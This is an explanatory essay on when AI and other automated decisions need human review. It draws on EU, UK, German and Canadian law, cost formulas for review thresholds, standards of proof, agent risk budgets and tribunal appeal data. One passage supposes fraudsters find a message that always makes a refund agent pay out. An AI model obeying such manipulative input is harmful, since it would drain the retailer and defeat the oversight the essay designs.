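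IRCC's tool for study permit extensions is in Level II, with a raw risk score of 58, so the directive would let it decide alone. Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) reports that the tool can neither refuse an application nor recommend refusal. If it can't approve someone's eligibility, it passes the file to an officer. An officer also checks every applicant for security and criminal concerns. IRCC does not show officers the tool's rules or analysis, to discourage them from simply deferring to it.

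Immigration News Canada suggests that the tool's mistakes would probably cause only delay. That is true when the tool fails to recognise an eligible student, but it could also approve an ineligible one. An officer can overturn the approval, but may not notice the mistake while checking for something else. IRCC has mainly protected applicants from wrongful refusals, which makes sense if those do more harm than wrongful approvals.

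### Significant decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers companies as well as public bodies. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

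This is a single threshold that doesn't require calculating a score. An $80 refund is almost certainly below it, but a $2,000 refund is harder to judge. The article does not mention reversibility, although guidance from European data protection authorities treats a prolonged or permanent effect as a sign of significance.

Because of the word "solely", an organisation could seemingly avoid the rule by having a person accept a machine's recommendation. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned a woman down after receiving her score, and SCHUFA would not tell her in detail how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

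The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the lender's decision counted, the woman could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and the agency wouldn't have to tell her. The Court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

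The same reasoning could apply to an AI agent that only advises. If a software firm's agent gives each of a retailer's refund customers a fraud score, and the retailer's clerks refuse nearly everyone with a high score, the scoring may be the decision that Article 22 regulates. The judgment leaves open how strongly someone must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. The retailer could roughly estimate its clerks' reliance by counting how often they disagree with the agent, though a low number might mean only that the agent is usually right.

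The Court has also strengthened people's right to an explanation. Rödl & Partner's *France* discusses the Court's ruling of 27 February 2025 on the conflict between that right and trade secrets. A phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she had a right to an understandable account of how the credit firm had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a firm claims that details are secret, it has to show them to a court or regulator, which decides what the person may see. The case suggests that a small sum doesn't make a decision trivial, since people need phones.

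The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a proposal to simplify the EU's digital laws, would reword Article 22 of the GDPR to list when organisations may make significant decisions by machine. The current text begins with people's right not to be subject to such decisions. The proposal would also settle a dispute about the contract exception. Customers can currently argue that automation isn't "necessary" for a contract if a person could make the same decision, but the new wording would allow automation even then. The changes take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt them.

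### Britain's looser rule and Germany's different one

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which the law firm Hogan Lovells describes as a near-prohibition. Organisations can now automate significant decisions on any lawful basis, including their legitimate interests, if they tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Most of the protection now comes after the decision, and because these safeguards do not require a person to step in before it takes effect, they work best when mistakes are easy to reverse.

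A stricter rule remains for special category data, which includes information about health, religion and ethnic origin. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* explains that organisations may not base a significant decision on such data without meaningful human involvement. There are exceptions if the person explicitly consents, or if the law requires or authorises the processing and the processing also meets a public interest test. The rule applies even when a decision relies only partly on such data. A refund agent may therefore have to involve a clerk in a large claim that mentions an injury, but not in an equally large claim about a sofa. Sensitive data is a poor measure of stakes, because a decision can ruin someone financially without using any.

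Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a public authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion means the law lets the official choose between outcomes. A margin of assessment means the official must apply a vague standard, such as a candidate's suitability for a post, and courts give the result only limited review.

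The amount at stake does not matter under section 35a. A computer may demand €50,000 from a company if a law permits automation and a formula fixes the result, but it may not decide whether to waive a €20 late fee out of fairness. One advantage of this rule is that an authority can apply it by reading the statute, without predicting harm. It also stops software from turning a flexible standard into a rigid one. But section 35a provides little protection when a computer applies a strict rule to the wrong facts. German tax law partly deals with that problem by letting taxpayers write in a free-text field on their return, which sends the case to an official.

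Canada scores discretion as one risk among many. A system that exercises judgement gets extra risk points, but it may still decide alone if its total score is low enough. The table compares what the refund agent could do if each rule applied to it, though only the EU and UK rules cover private retailers.

| Rule | What the limit depends on | What the refund agent could settle alone |
|---|---|---|
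| Canadian directive | The whole system's risk score | Probably every claim |
| GDPR Article 22 | Whether the decision significantly affects the person, and whether an exception applies | Ordinary claims, and larger ones if an exception applies |
| UK 2025 Act | Whether a significant decision uses special category data | Almost every claim, as long as customers can get a person to look again |
| German section 35a | Legal permission and the absence of discretion | Claims of any size where the refund policy dictates the answer, but no goodwill refunds |

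### Is there a right to a human decision?

Article 22 and the upper Canadian levels both suggest that people should not have to accept certain decisions from a machine. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, found no general justification for such a right. Huq considered accuracy, people's interest in participating and hearing reasons, a duty to treat them as individuals, and automation's wider harms to society as possible grounds. Huq instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court to protect due process, privacy and equality.

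Accuracy is the weakest basis for a right to a human decision. If the refund agent gets 2% of claims wrong and clerks get 4% wrong, a customer who insists on a clerk doubles their risk of a mistake. Participation and reasons are stronger bases, but organisations can provide both without giving the decision to a person. The agent can ask the customer for evidence and explain which part of the policy it applied. A clerk might do neither, and a clerk's stated reasons aren't always the real ones. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for a right to challenge automated decisions. Someone who accepts both proposals would ask for a good decision and a fair chance to dispute it, whether a person or an AI system makes it.

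In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who make certain judgements should be open to the same judgement themselves. A juror who votes to convict lives under the same criminal law as the defendant and could one day stand trial. A machine can't go to prison, however accurate it is, so this argument for human decisions doesn't depend on error rates.

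This argument seems strongest for criminal punishment, where citizens condemn a fellow citizen. It is weaker for many official decisions, because the people who make them will probably never be subject to them. An immigration officer who is a citizen, for instance, does not risk deportation. The argument has very little force for decisions about customer refunds. At most, it would reserve a limited set of decisions for people.

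Another argument for these limits is that officials have the discretion to make an exception when a rule would have an absurd or cruel result. Older administrative software could only follow fixed rules, but current AI models can read a letter about a family emergency and recommend an exception. The argument now has to be that AI models should not hold that power, even if they would use it well. One reason is that voters and courts can hold an official accountable for a choice. A minister can answer for a system too, and it may be easier to examine how one system treats 10,000 cases than how 50 officials do. However, one system can repeat the same bad judgement 10,000 times before anyone examines it.

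A right to a human decision also protects people only if the human really decides. In draft guidance, the UK's data protection regulator expects reviewers to have real authority, understand the basis of the system's output and be able to override it, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. The Dutch regulator wants reviewers to consider all relevant factors, not just the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. But an officer with full authority to disagree may never use it if they have only two minutes for each file. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations must keep assessing whether human control works, because ineffective oversight could leave people worse off.

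Like any appeal, the right to contest a decision helps only if the affected person notices the mistake in time. Canada's underpaid insurance claimants might never suspect a mistake, and a later hearing came too late for the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*. Decisions that are hard to repair therefore need a check before they take effect. Anyone who rejects the argument from role reversal should want a human to do that check only if people catch errors that a second AI system would miss.

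## Calculating where the threshold should lie

A human check is worth having when it prevents more loss than it costs. If the refund desk's clerks review all 10,000 of the month's claims and correct 60% of the agent's 200 errors, they fix 120 errors for $150,000, or $1,250 per error. Review therefore saves money only on claims above $1,250.

### The break-even stake

Let c be the cost of reviewing one decision, p the error rate, d the catch rate and r the recovery share. A decision with stake S, made without review, has an expected loss of p × S. Later correction makes good a share r of that, leaving p × S × (1 − r). A reviewer who catches a share d of the errors prevents the same share of the remaining loss, so review pays when p × d × (1 − r) × S is greater than c. The threshold belongs at the stake where the two are equal:

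S = c / (p × d × (1 − r))

With c = $15, p = 2%, d = 60% and r = 0, the threshold is $1,250. If later correction recovers 80% of the loss, the threshold rises to $6,250, because each error a clerk prevents saves only a fifth as much. If nothing else changes, an agent that makes half as many errors can decide claims twice as large.

Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge, used similar arithmetic to apply the *Mathews* factors in *Sutton v. City of Milwaukee* (1982), where drivers wanted notice and a hearing before the city towed their illegally parked cars. He measured the benefit of a hearing as the value of what the owner could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it by mistake. Both were small, since owners lost the use of a car for a few hours and police rarely misjudged whether a car was illegally parked. The city would have lost a lot by giving notice, because owners would have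 driven away before the notice reached them and the city would have had to give up towing. The cost of review therefore includes losses caused by the delay. At the refund desk, $15 is too low an estimate of that cost if customers also suffer from the wait.

In *Van Harken v. City of Chicago* (1997), Posner also accounted for the share of errors a check would catch. Drivers contesting parking tickets wanted the officers who wrote them to attend the hearings. Posner supposed that hearings without the officer wrongly found 5% of drivers liable, and that the officer's presence would halve this. With an average fine of $55, the benefit was $1.38 per hearing, while attending would take the officer about two hours. Even if those two hours cost only $60, the break-even fine would be $2,400, and the maximum fine was $100. Posner called the calculation "inexact, to say the least", but his guesses would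 have to be wrong by a factor of 24 to change the result.

The Chicago case also shows how easily an organisation can overestimate the recovery share. The city pointed out that drivers could appeal to a court, but Posner gave this no weight because filing an appeal cost $200, twice the largest possible fine. At the refund desk, if only 30% of wrongly refused customers complain and the retailer reimburses 90% of their loss, the recovery share is 27%, and the threshold is about $1,700 instead of $6,250.

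Wrong payments and wrong refusals can also need different thresholds. The retailer may recover almost nothing from a customer it paid by mistake, so a clerk should review payments above $1,250. If the retailer repairs 80% of the loss from wrong refusals, the agent can refuse claims of up to $6,250 without review. The threshold for refusals is then higher, even though a refusal looks like the harsher decision, but this holds only if wrongly refused customers do get their money.

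### When review does harm

Clerks also change some decisions that were right. Suppose they wrongly overturn 1% of the agent's correct decisions, and each such mistake costs as much as one of the agent's own. Across 10,000 claims they still fix 120 errors, but they add 98 new ones (1% of 9,800). The retailer has paid $150,000 to remove 22 errors, so the threshold rises to about $6,800. If w is the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn, the formula becomes:

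S = c / ((1 − r) × (p × d − (1 − p) × w))

| Recovery share | Correct decisions wrongly overturned | Net errors removed per 10,000 claims | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 120 | $1,250 |
| 80% | 0% | 120 | $6,250 |
| 0% | 1% | 22 | about $6,800 |
| 80% | 1% | 22 | about $34,000 |

When (1 − p) × w is greater than p × d, reviewers add more errors than they remove, so review does harm at any stake. For the refund agent, this happens when clerks wrongly overturn more than about 1.2% of correct decisions. Higher stakes then make review more harmful, because each added error does more damage. The threshold is therefore very sensitive to how often reviewers overturn correct decisions, which few organisations are likely to know.

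A more accurate agent makes this problem worse. If clerks still catch 60% of errors and wrongly overturn 1% of correct decisions, their review adds more errors than it removes once the agent's error rate falls below about 1.6%. At an error rate of 1%, the agent alone would make 100 errors in 10,000 claims. With review there would be 139, including 40 that the clerks missed and 99 that they introduced. The retailer could limit the damage by requiring two clerks to agree before overturning a decision, though this would cost more.

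A retailer can do better than a single dollar limit if the agent's confidence is reliable. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a case-by-case rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. If q is the probability that the software is right, L the loss from an error, c the cost of review and e the chance that an error remains after review, then review is worth its cost when q is less than 1 − e − c/L. If review by a clerk costs $15 and leaves 1% of claims wrong, the agent should ask for review of a $1,000 claim when it is less than 97.5% sure, and of a $10,000 claim when it is less than 98.85% sure. It should never ask for review of a $15 claim. The rule sends doubtful medium-sized claims to clerks and lets the agent settle some clear-cut large ones. It is less reliable if the claims that are hard for the agent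 are also hard for the clerks, and Lonkar warns about errors of this kind.

The catch rate may also depend on the threshold. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as more cases arrive, so the best threshold depends on the workload. Suppose the retailer lowers its limit and the extra claims reduce the clerks' catch rate from 60% to 20%. Without recovery or wrongful overturning, the break-even stake is then $3,750. The retailer would be paying for many reviews that do little good, and the clerks would miss more errors in large claims, where review matters most. The retailer should calculate the threshold using the catch rate that clerks will have at the resulting workload.

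### How sure a decider must be before acting

A related calculation gives the confidence that anyone, human or machine, should have before taking an action that could be wrong. Let A be the loss from acting wrongly and I the loss from wrongly failing to act. If q is the probability that the action is right, acting has an expected loss of (1 − q) × A and not acting has an expected loss of q × I. Acting is better when q is greater than:

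A / (A + I)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* applies this rule to standards of proof. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they may be in an ordinary lawsuit over money, the threshold is 50%. A fuller calculation would also count the benefits of correct decisions.

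The required confidence depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If both losses were ten times as large, it would still be 90%, but review would be ten times as valuable. High stakes alone are therefore a reason to check a decision but don't favour either side.

The two calculations can be combined when a system can act, hold back or ask a person. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives a break-even cost of review for systems that send unclear cases to an expert. If wrongly accusing a customer of fraud costs $900 and missing a fraud costs $100, a refund agent without a clerk should accuse a customer only if it is more than 90% sure of fraud. If a clerk can prevent 60% of the expected loss for $15, the agent should ask for help whenever it is between 25% and about 97% sure. Outside that range, the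 expected loss is too small to justify the $15.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions under a 90% standard depends on how the probabilities of guilt are spread across cases, so the standard does not guarantee a ratio of nine to one. If almost every defendant is either clearly guilty or clearly innocent, there will be few mistakes of either kind.

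Philosophers also disagree about whether a high probability is ever enough by itself. In one well-known thought experiment, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and nothing shows which prisoner took no part. A prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, but most people think it would be wrong to convict him on that basis. An AI agent could face a similar problem when judging a new claim from an address where 95% of past claims were fraudulent. Some philosophers think the reluctance to convict is a bias, since eyewitnesses are often less reliable than statistics. The retailer can partly avoid the dispute by requiring some evidence about the particular claim before it accuses anyone.

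### Kaplow's objection

In *Burden of Proof* (2012), Louis Kaplow, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, challenges any standard of proof defined as a required probability. He argues that such a standard takes the cases before a court as given, even though the standard affects what people do before any case begins. If courts accept weaker evidence, they deter more harmful acts but also discourage more harmless acts that might look suspicious. In his view, the best standard balances these two effects.

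Suppose a slightly lower standard raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110. The change deters people who would have gained between 100 and 110 from the act, about 105 on average. If each act does 300 of harm to others, society gains about 195 for each one deterred. The same change might raise the expected penalty for a harmless act from 10 to 12, which discourages people who would have gained about 11. Lowering the standard is then worthwhile if it discourages fewer than about 18 harmless acts for each harmful act it deters. Because this calculation doesn't use the probability that a particular defendant is guilty, Kaplow concludes that the best standard could correspond to any probability.

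Suppose an agent at a refund desk refuses claims that are at least 90% likely to be fraudulent, and a suspicious pattern appears in 90 fraudulent claims and 10 honest ones. The agent refuses all 100. If most of the fraudsters then give up, the pattern might appear the next month in 9 fraudulent claims and 10 honest ones. The probability of fraud is now 47%, so under the same rule the agent pays all 19, and the fraudsters have a reason to come back. A rule designed to deter fraud might keep refusing some of these claims, but it would risk refusing honest customers too.

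Kaplow's objection is much weaker for decisions about what someone may do in future, such as whether to grant a licence or give a treatment. The people involved have not yet acted, so there is less past behaviour for the rule to influence. For these decisions, Kaplow's formula uses the number of harmful and harmless cases, the strength of the evidence and how bad each mistake would be, much like the loss-ratio rule. Kaplow notes that a vaccine can be worthwhile for someone with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching the disease, because the vaccine costs little and the disease does great harm. The loss-ratio rule is therefore a better fit for an AI system that prescribes acne cream than for one that bans customers for fraud.

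Kaplow's approach also needs information that is hard to get, including how many people are close to being deterred or discouraged. Kaplow accepts this but replies that probability standards need much of the same information, and that being easy to apply doesn't justify a rule that ignores what matters. A retailer can at least check whether fraud and honest claims rise or fall after it changes the standard.

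### The value of waiting

The break-even formula compares acting now with getting a review, but sometimes it is better to wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this for environmental decisions, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. A government that leaves a wild valley alone can still build there later, but if it builds now and then learns that the valley was precious, it can't restore what it destroyed. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

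Suppose an AI agent is deciding whether to delete a company's old records, which cost $50 a month to store. Deleting them now saves $600 over the next year. There is a 5% chance of a lawsuit in which losing the records would cost $10,000, so the expected loss from deletion is $500. Deleting the records now is therefore $100 better on average than keeping them for the year. But if the company will know in a month whether there will be a lawsuit, the agent can wait and delete the records only if there won't be one. Waiting gives a 95% chance of saving $550, which is worth about $522, or about $422 more than deleting the records now.

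The OECD explains that waiting has this value only if the future is uncertain, the action is irreversible and new information will arrive. An agent that holds a deletion for 30 days gains nothing if nobody learns anything in that time. Waiting also doesn't always require a human reviewer. If the agent can check for itself whether a lawsuit has begun, a compulsory delay may work as well as prior review and cost less.

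The original argument assumes that the information will arrive whether or not anyone acts. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) calls this independent learning and confirms that it strengthens the case for postponing irreversible development. The argument is weaker when people can learn only by acting. A retailer won't learn how well its agent handles $3,000 claims if it never gives the agent any, though it could have the agent record what it would decide while clerks make the real decisions. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) adds that some results change when the choice is a matter of degree instead of all or nothing. In the records example, the agent might delete the duplicates immediately and keep one copy of everything until the company knows more.

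### Where averages mislead

Using the average error rate of 2% for every claim can put the threshold in the wrong place. Suppose 9,500 of the month's claims are for less than $500, and the agent gets 1.8% of those wrong and 5.8% of the other 500 claims. The overall rate is still 2%, but the break-even stake for the larger claims is about $430. Clerks should therefore check every claim above $500, whereas the average rate would leave those between $500 and $1,250 unchecked. This pattern is likely because large claims attract fraudsters and an agent will have seen fewer of them. An organisation should calculate the threshold from the error rate near the limit it is considering.

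Errors with a common cause are a bigger problem. If the agent's mistakes are independent, it will make about 160 to 240 errors in nearly every month. But suppose the agent misreads an update to the refund policy and refuses every claim for one popular product. If there are 500 of these claims in a month, at $80 each, customers lose $40,000. Each claim is far below $1,250, so under the formula nobody would review them.

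But a clerk who recognises one of these errors can correct the policy that caused all 500, which makes that one review worth much more than $80. This is a strong reason to check some small claims at random. If clerks recognise the error 60% of the time, checking 100 random claims has about a 95% chance of revealing it and costs only $1,500. The clerks have to judge the claims independently, because if they have misread the policy in the same way, they will approve every refusal.

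One error can also cause others, as when the agent wrongly records an item as returned and a second agent sells it to someone else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in its cost model. Let h be the expected harm from one unreviewed action before counting any errors it causes, c the cost of reviewing one action, and a the share of actions that nobody reviews. The total harm per unreviewed action is h × (1 + βa), where β measures how strongly errors spread. If β is zero, it is best under this model to review every action when h is greater than c, and none when h is less. If errors do spread, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when h is less than c. The best share to leave unreviewed is then (c − h) / (2βh), up to a maximum of 100%.

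In the paper's illustration, people should review about a fifth of an agent's actions when the expected harm per action is a third of the cost of review, and almost all of them when the harm is 80% of that cost. These numbers depend on an assumed value of β. For an $80 refund, the expected harm is only $1.60, so β would have to be greater than about 4 for any review to be worth its cost. The model also assumes that review prevents all the harm, so it overstates the benefit of review.

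A threshold based on expected loss can be unsafe when losses are rare but extreme. A 2% chance of losing $1,000 and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $2 million both have an expected loss of $20. If review costs $15 and has a 60% catch rate, neither is worth reviewing. But a company with $1 million in reserves can survive many $1,000 losses and cannot survive one of $2 million. If its agents take 100,000 actions with the rarer risk in a year, there is about a 63% chance of at least one $2 million loss. Such losses are also probably too rare for anyone to estimate their probability well.

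*Insuring Every Action* (2026) borrows a method from insurance. Before an agent takes an action with side effects, the software sets a cautious price on the action and compares it with a reserve that shrinks as the agent uses its authority. If the price exceeds the remaining reserve, the agent must choose a safer action or ask for approval. This protects against ruin better than comparing averages, but someone still has to price events that have rarely or never happened.

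The formula also gives the wrong answer if an organisation counts only its own losses. A retailer that wrongly refuses a $1,000 claim keeps $1,000, so its accounts may show a profit from the mistake. Counting everyone's gains and losses could also go wrong, because the retailer's gain would cancel the customer's loss and make wrongful refusals seem harmless. In the parking case, Posner counted the whole fine as a loss to the innocent driver, without subtracting what the city gained. The retailer should likewise count the customer's full loss, including consequences such as overdraft fees, without subtracting its own gain.

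Some harms, such as pain or the loss of privacy, have no obvious price. One way to handle them is to use the formula in reverse, to find the price that a decision implies. Suppose a clinic lets an AI system prescribe alone when a physician's check would cost $30, the system gets 0.5% of prescriptions wrong, and the physician would catch 60% of those errors. If none of the harm can be undone later, the clinic is acting as though the average wrong prescription does less than $10,000 of harm. Doctors and patients may find it easier to judge whether that figure is reasonable than to name a price themselves.

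Another way is to set a separate limit on the most serious errors, which good results elsewhere cannot offset. Lonkar proves that under any weighted average, one system can beat another overall while doing worse on the measure that matters most. Lonkar therefore requires software to stay within a maximum error rate for each critical kind of fact before it may process documents alone. A clinic could similarly require a very low rate of dangerous drug interactions, however much time the system saved. Choosing the maximum rate still requires a value judgement.

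### Limiting total exposure

A limit on each decision doesn't limit how many decisions an agent makes. An agent with a $1,250 limit could approve 10,000 claims of $1,200 in one night and pay out $12 million. If 2% of the payments were wrong, the loss would be $240,000. If fraudsters had found a message that always got the agent to pay, the loss could be the whole $12 million. A single customer could also avoid review by splitting a $6,000 claim into five claims of $1,200.

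*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) studies this problem for groups of AI agents acting for the same person or organisation. Separate checks approved every action, yet together the actions exceeded the overall risk limit by up to 48 times. The paper proposes a shared account that software charges before any irreversible action takes effect, blocking any action that would overdraw it. This kept the total within the limit in every test run that charged actions correctly. Setting the right charge is still an open problem when the effects of one action depend on another.

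The retailer can work out a total limit from the largest loss it could accept before someone notices a problem. Let M be that loss and f the largest share of decisions that could plausibly be wrong at once. The total value of the decisions the agent may make before a person checks them is then:

M / (f × (1 − r))

Suppose the retailer can accept a loss of $100,000. If every decision could be wrong and none of the money could be recovered, the agent may pay out $100,000 between checks, or 80 claims at the $1,250 limit. If the retailer is confident that no single fault could affect more than a quarter of payments, the total rises to $400,000. Using the usual 2% error rate for f would allow $5 million, but that is safe only if the errors are independent. The retailer also needs to count refusals, because they can harm many customers without any money leaving its account.

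Even if each agent stays within its own budget, the company's total risk may be too high. For example, one agent might refund a customer for a missing laptop while another sends a replacement. Each would stay within its budget, but the retailer would compensate the customer twice, so it also needs a combined limit for each order. *CENTRY* (2026) sets budgets for three components of a system's risk and shows that together they limit the overall risk only if the extra risk from interactions between the components is also limited. If that extra risk is at most ε, the overall limit is the sum of the budgets plus ε. In complex systems, someone may need to estimate ε instead of assuming that it is small.

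## How often people challenge the decisions of online tribunals

The refund example assumed that 30% of wrongly refused customers would complain. Online tribunals are useful for checking such guesses because they handle many fairly small disputes and publish how often people challenge the results. Their figures cover both correct and wrong decisions, so they don't show what share of mistakes people report. Challenge rates range from about a third of decisions to about one in 400, and much of the difference seems to come from how much effort a challenge takes.

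### From guided questions to a decision

The Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT) in British Columbia opened in 2016 and was Canada's first online tribunal. It handles small claims, disputes in condominium buildings (called "strata" disputes in the province), some claims about vehicle accidents, disputes within societies and cooperatives, and claims about intimate images shared without consent. Software guides people through the process, but a human tribunal member makes every binding decision.

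Someone with a dispute starts with the Solution Explorer, a free, anonymous online tool with simple questions, legal information and template letters. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT)'s *2024/2025 Annual Report*, people used it 35,146 times in the year to March 2025, and the CRT received about a quarter as many claims. The CRT thinks many of the other users solved their problems themselves, though some may have given up.

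If the person files a claim, the other side receives a notice and must respond by a deadline. The two sides can then negotiate on a private online platform. If that fails, a CRT case manager tries to help them agree, which the CRT calls facilitation. If they still disagree, a tribunal member decides the dispute, usually from written arguments and evidence that both sides upload. Courts can enforce the decision like one of their own. Intimate image claims skip negotiation. They took 58 days on average, compared with 277 days for all disputes.

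The CRT can award up to $5,000 (all amounts here are in Canadian dollars) in a small claim. Since March 2025 this has included losses from breaches of consumer protection law. A party who prefers a judge can ask for an exemption within 14 days of the other side's response, according to the Provincial Court of British Columbia. The limit for injuries in vehicle accidents between April 2019 and April 2021 is $50,000, and strata disputes have no limit. The Government of British Columbia's *Intimate Image Claims Regulation* (2026) sets a maximum of $75,000 for intimate image claims, up from $5,000 before March 2026.

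The CRT closed 6,928 disputes in 2024/25:

| Outcome | Disputes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Settled or withdrawn | 3,740 | 54% |
| Final decision | 1,598 | 23% |
| Default or non-compliance decision | 1,097 | 16% |
| CRT refused to resolve the dispute | 286 | 4% |
| CRT refused to accept the claim | 207 | 3% |

In a final decision, a tribunal member rules on the merits after both sides have had a chance to submit evidence. A default decision goes against a party who did not respond, and the CRT generally assumes this party is liable. A non-compliance decision deals with someone who broke the CRT's rules or ignored its orders. The CRT made 1,009 default decisions and 88 non-compliance decisions.

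Almost all of the default and non-compliance decisions (1,044) were in small claims, which also had 1,081 final decisions. So in about half of the small claims that a member had to decide, one side had never responded or had stopped following the process.

### Challenging a CRT decision

A party who loses at the CRT has no right to a fresh hearing elsewhere, but can apply to the British Columbia Supreme Court for judicial review, in which a judge considers whether the CRT acted fairly and within the law. People filed 33 applications in 2024/25, or about 2 for every 100 final decisions. This ratio only approximates the share of final decisions that people challenge, because an application can concern a decision from an earlier year or one that was not final. It was between 1.7 and 2.1 per 100 in each of the last three years.

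Judicial review takes a lot of effort for a small dispute. In one case, the CRT ordered a contractor to pay a homeowner $3,000 for poor ceiling repairs. The contractor objected in court that the homeowner had not let his expert into the house, but the judge noted that the contractor had never asked the CRT to order an inspection, and dismissed the case. In another, a building's owners' association went through two levels of court over about two years to establish that an inflatable hot tub was not "patio furniture".

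People who missed the original process have an easier remedy, which is to ask the CRT itself to cancel a default or non-compliance decision. The CRT ruled on 83 of these requests in 2024/25, or about 8 for every 100 default and non-compliance decisions, which is roughly four times the rate of judicial review. It granted 73 of them, generally because the person had never received the notice of the dispute. When the CRT grants a request, the case returns to the normal process.

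The CRT has become much more willing to grant these requests. It approved 158 of 368 (43%) in the three years to March 2022, compared with 88% in 2024/25. Its rules on delivering notices are more flexible than the courts', which makes it easier to start a claim but may also mean more respondents never hear about the claim against them.

### When objecting was easier

Until 2022, a party to a small claim could reject the CRT's decision by filing a "notice of objection", without having to show that the CRT had made a mistake. The notice set the decision aside, and either side could then take the dispute to the Provincial Court. A party who objected and then did no better in court risked a financial penalty. From January 2019, parties in default could not object.

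The Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT)'s *2019/2020 Annual Report* records notices of objection in 132 small claims, equal to 15% of the final decisions that year. The CRT described this number as low because it was only 2.6% of the small claims it completed. The share of final decisions is the better measure of uptake, because most of the completed claims ended in a settlement, a withdrawal or a default decision, which nobody could object to.

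The province abolished the notice of objection in 2022, leaving judicial review as the main way to challenge a small claims decision. In 2023/24, the first full year afterwards, the CRT made 966 final decisions in small claims and parties filed 17 applications for judicial review. That is a rate of 1.8%, about an eighth of the rate under the notice of objection.

This drop is the best evidence from the CRT that the form of an appeal affects how many people use it. Parties had filed only nine judicial reviews of small claims in all the years up to March 2022, so a few people do seem to have switched from one procedure to the other, but most did not. Decisions may also have become more acceptable to the losing side over those years, but probably not by enough to explain the whole drop.

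The 15% figure may exaggerate how many people sincerely thought the CRT was wrong. Filing a notice cancelled the decision, so a party who owed money could file one to delay paying. An organisation that wants people to report mistakes could copy the simple form but let the decision stand while someone looks at the complaint.

Strata disputes show a smaller change in the same direction. Parties to strata claims filed before 2019 could ask the court for permission to appeal on a question of law, but parties to later claims can only seek judicial review. Up to March 2022, there were 78 appeals and judicial reviews for 1,563 final strata decisions, or about 5%. In the next three years, there were 19 for 807 decisions, or 2.4%.

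### Traffic penalties in England and Wales

The Traffic Penalty Tribunal hears appeals against penalties for parking, driving in bus lanes, failing to pay road charges and similar breaches in England (outside London) and Wales. A council or other authority makes the original decision when it issues the penalty, often on evidence from a camera that reads number plates.

A motorist can appeal to the tribunal only after the authority has rejected their objection. The appeal is free. According to the Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Annual Report 2025–26*, nearly 95% of appellants do everything online, and independent lawyers called adjudicators decide about 80% of cases on the documents alone. The rest have a hearing by phone or video. Neither side normally pays the other's costs, and the adjudicators ordered no such payments that year.

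The tribunal determined 21,514 appeals in 2025–26 and allowed 7,152 of them, about a third. In 4,831 of the successful appeals, the authority did not contest the case. This often happens because the motorist has sent new evidence, such as proof that they had already sold the car. Adjudicators refused 10,029 appeals, including 337 that motorists withdrew, and 1,070 cases ended in a settlement.

To work out uptake, we also need the number of penalties issued, which these figures don't include. PATROL (2026), the committee of local authorities that funds the tribunal, gives a total of 14,012,367. Motorists appealed against 34,380 of these penalties, or 0.25%. The 34,380 is a count of penalties, not cases, because one appeal can cover several penalties. It also includes sworn statements from motorists who say, for example, that they objected and never got a reply.

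London has a separate tribunal, where the share of penalties appealed is about twice as high. The Independent reported 47,935 appeals there in 2024–25 and put the share at 0.45%. But *Over 9.4m PCNs now issued in London annually* (Moran, 2025) gives a total of 9,462,185 penalties, which would make the share 0.51%. People who appealed in London won 49.4% of the time.

People object much more often at the earlier stage, when they only have to write to the council. Southend City Council's *Annual parking and enforcement report 2024* shows that people informally challenged 25,095 of 78,540 penalties in 2024–25, or 32%. Figures in Devon County Council's *Overturned Penalty Charge Notices (PCNs)* imply a rate of about 13% for the same year. The council cancelled 3,307 of the challenged penalties and rejected the challenges to 5,090.

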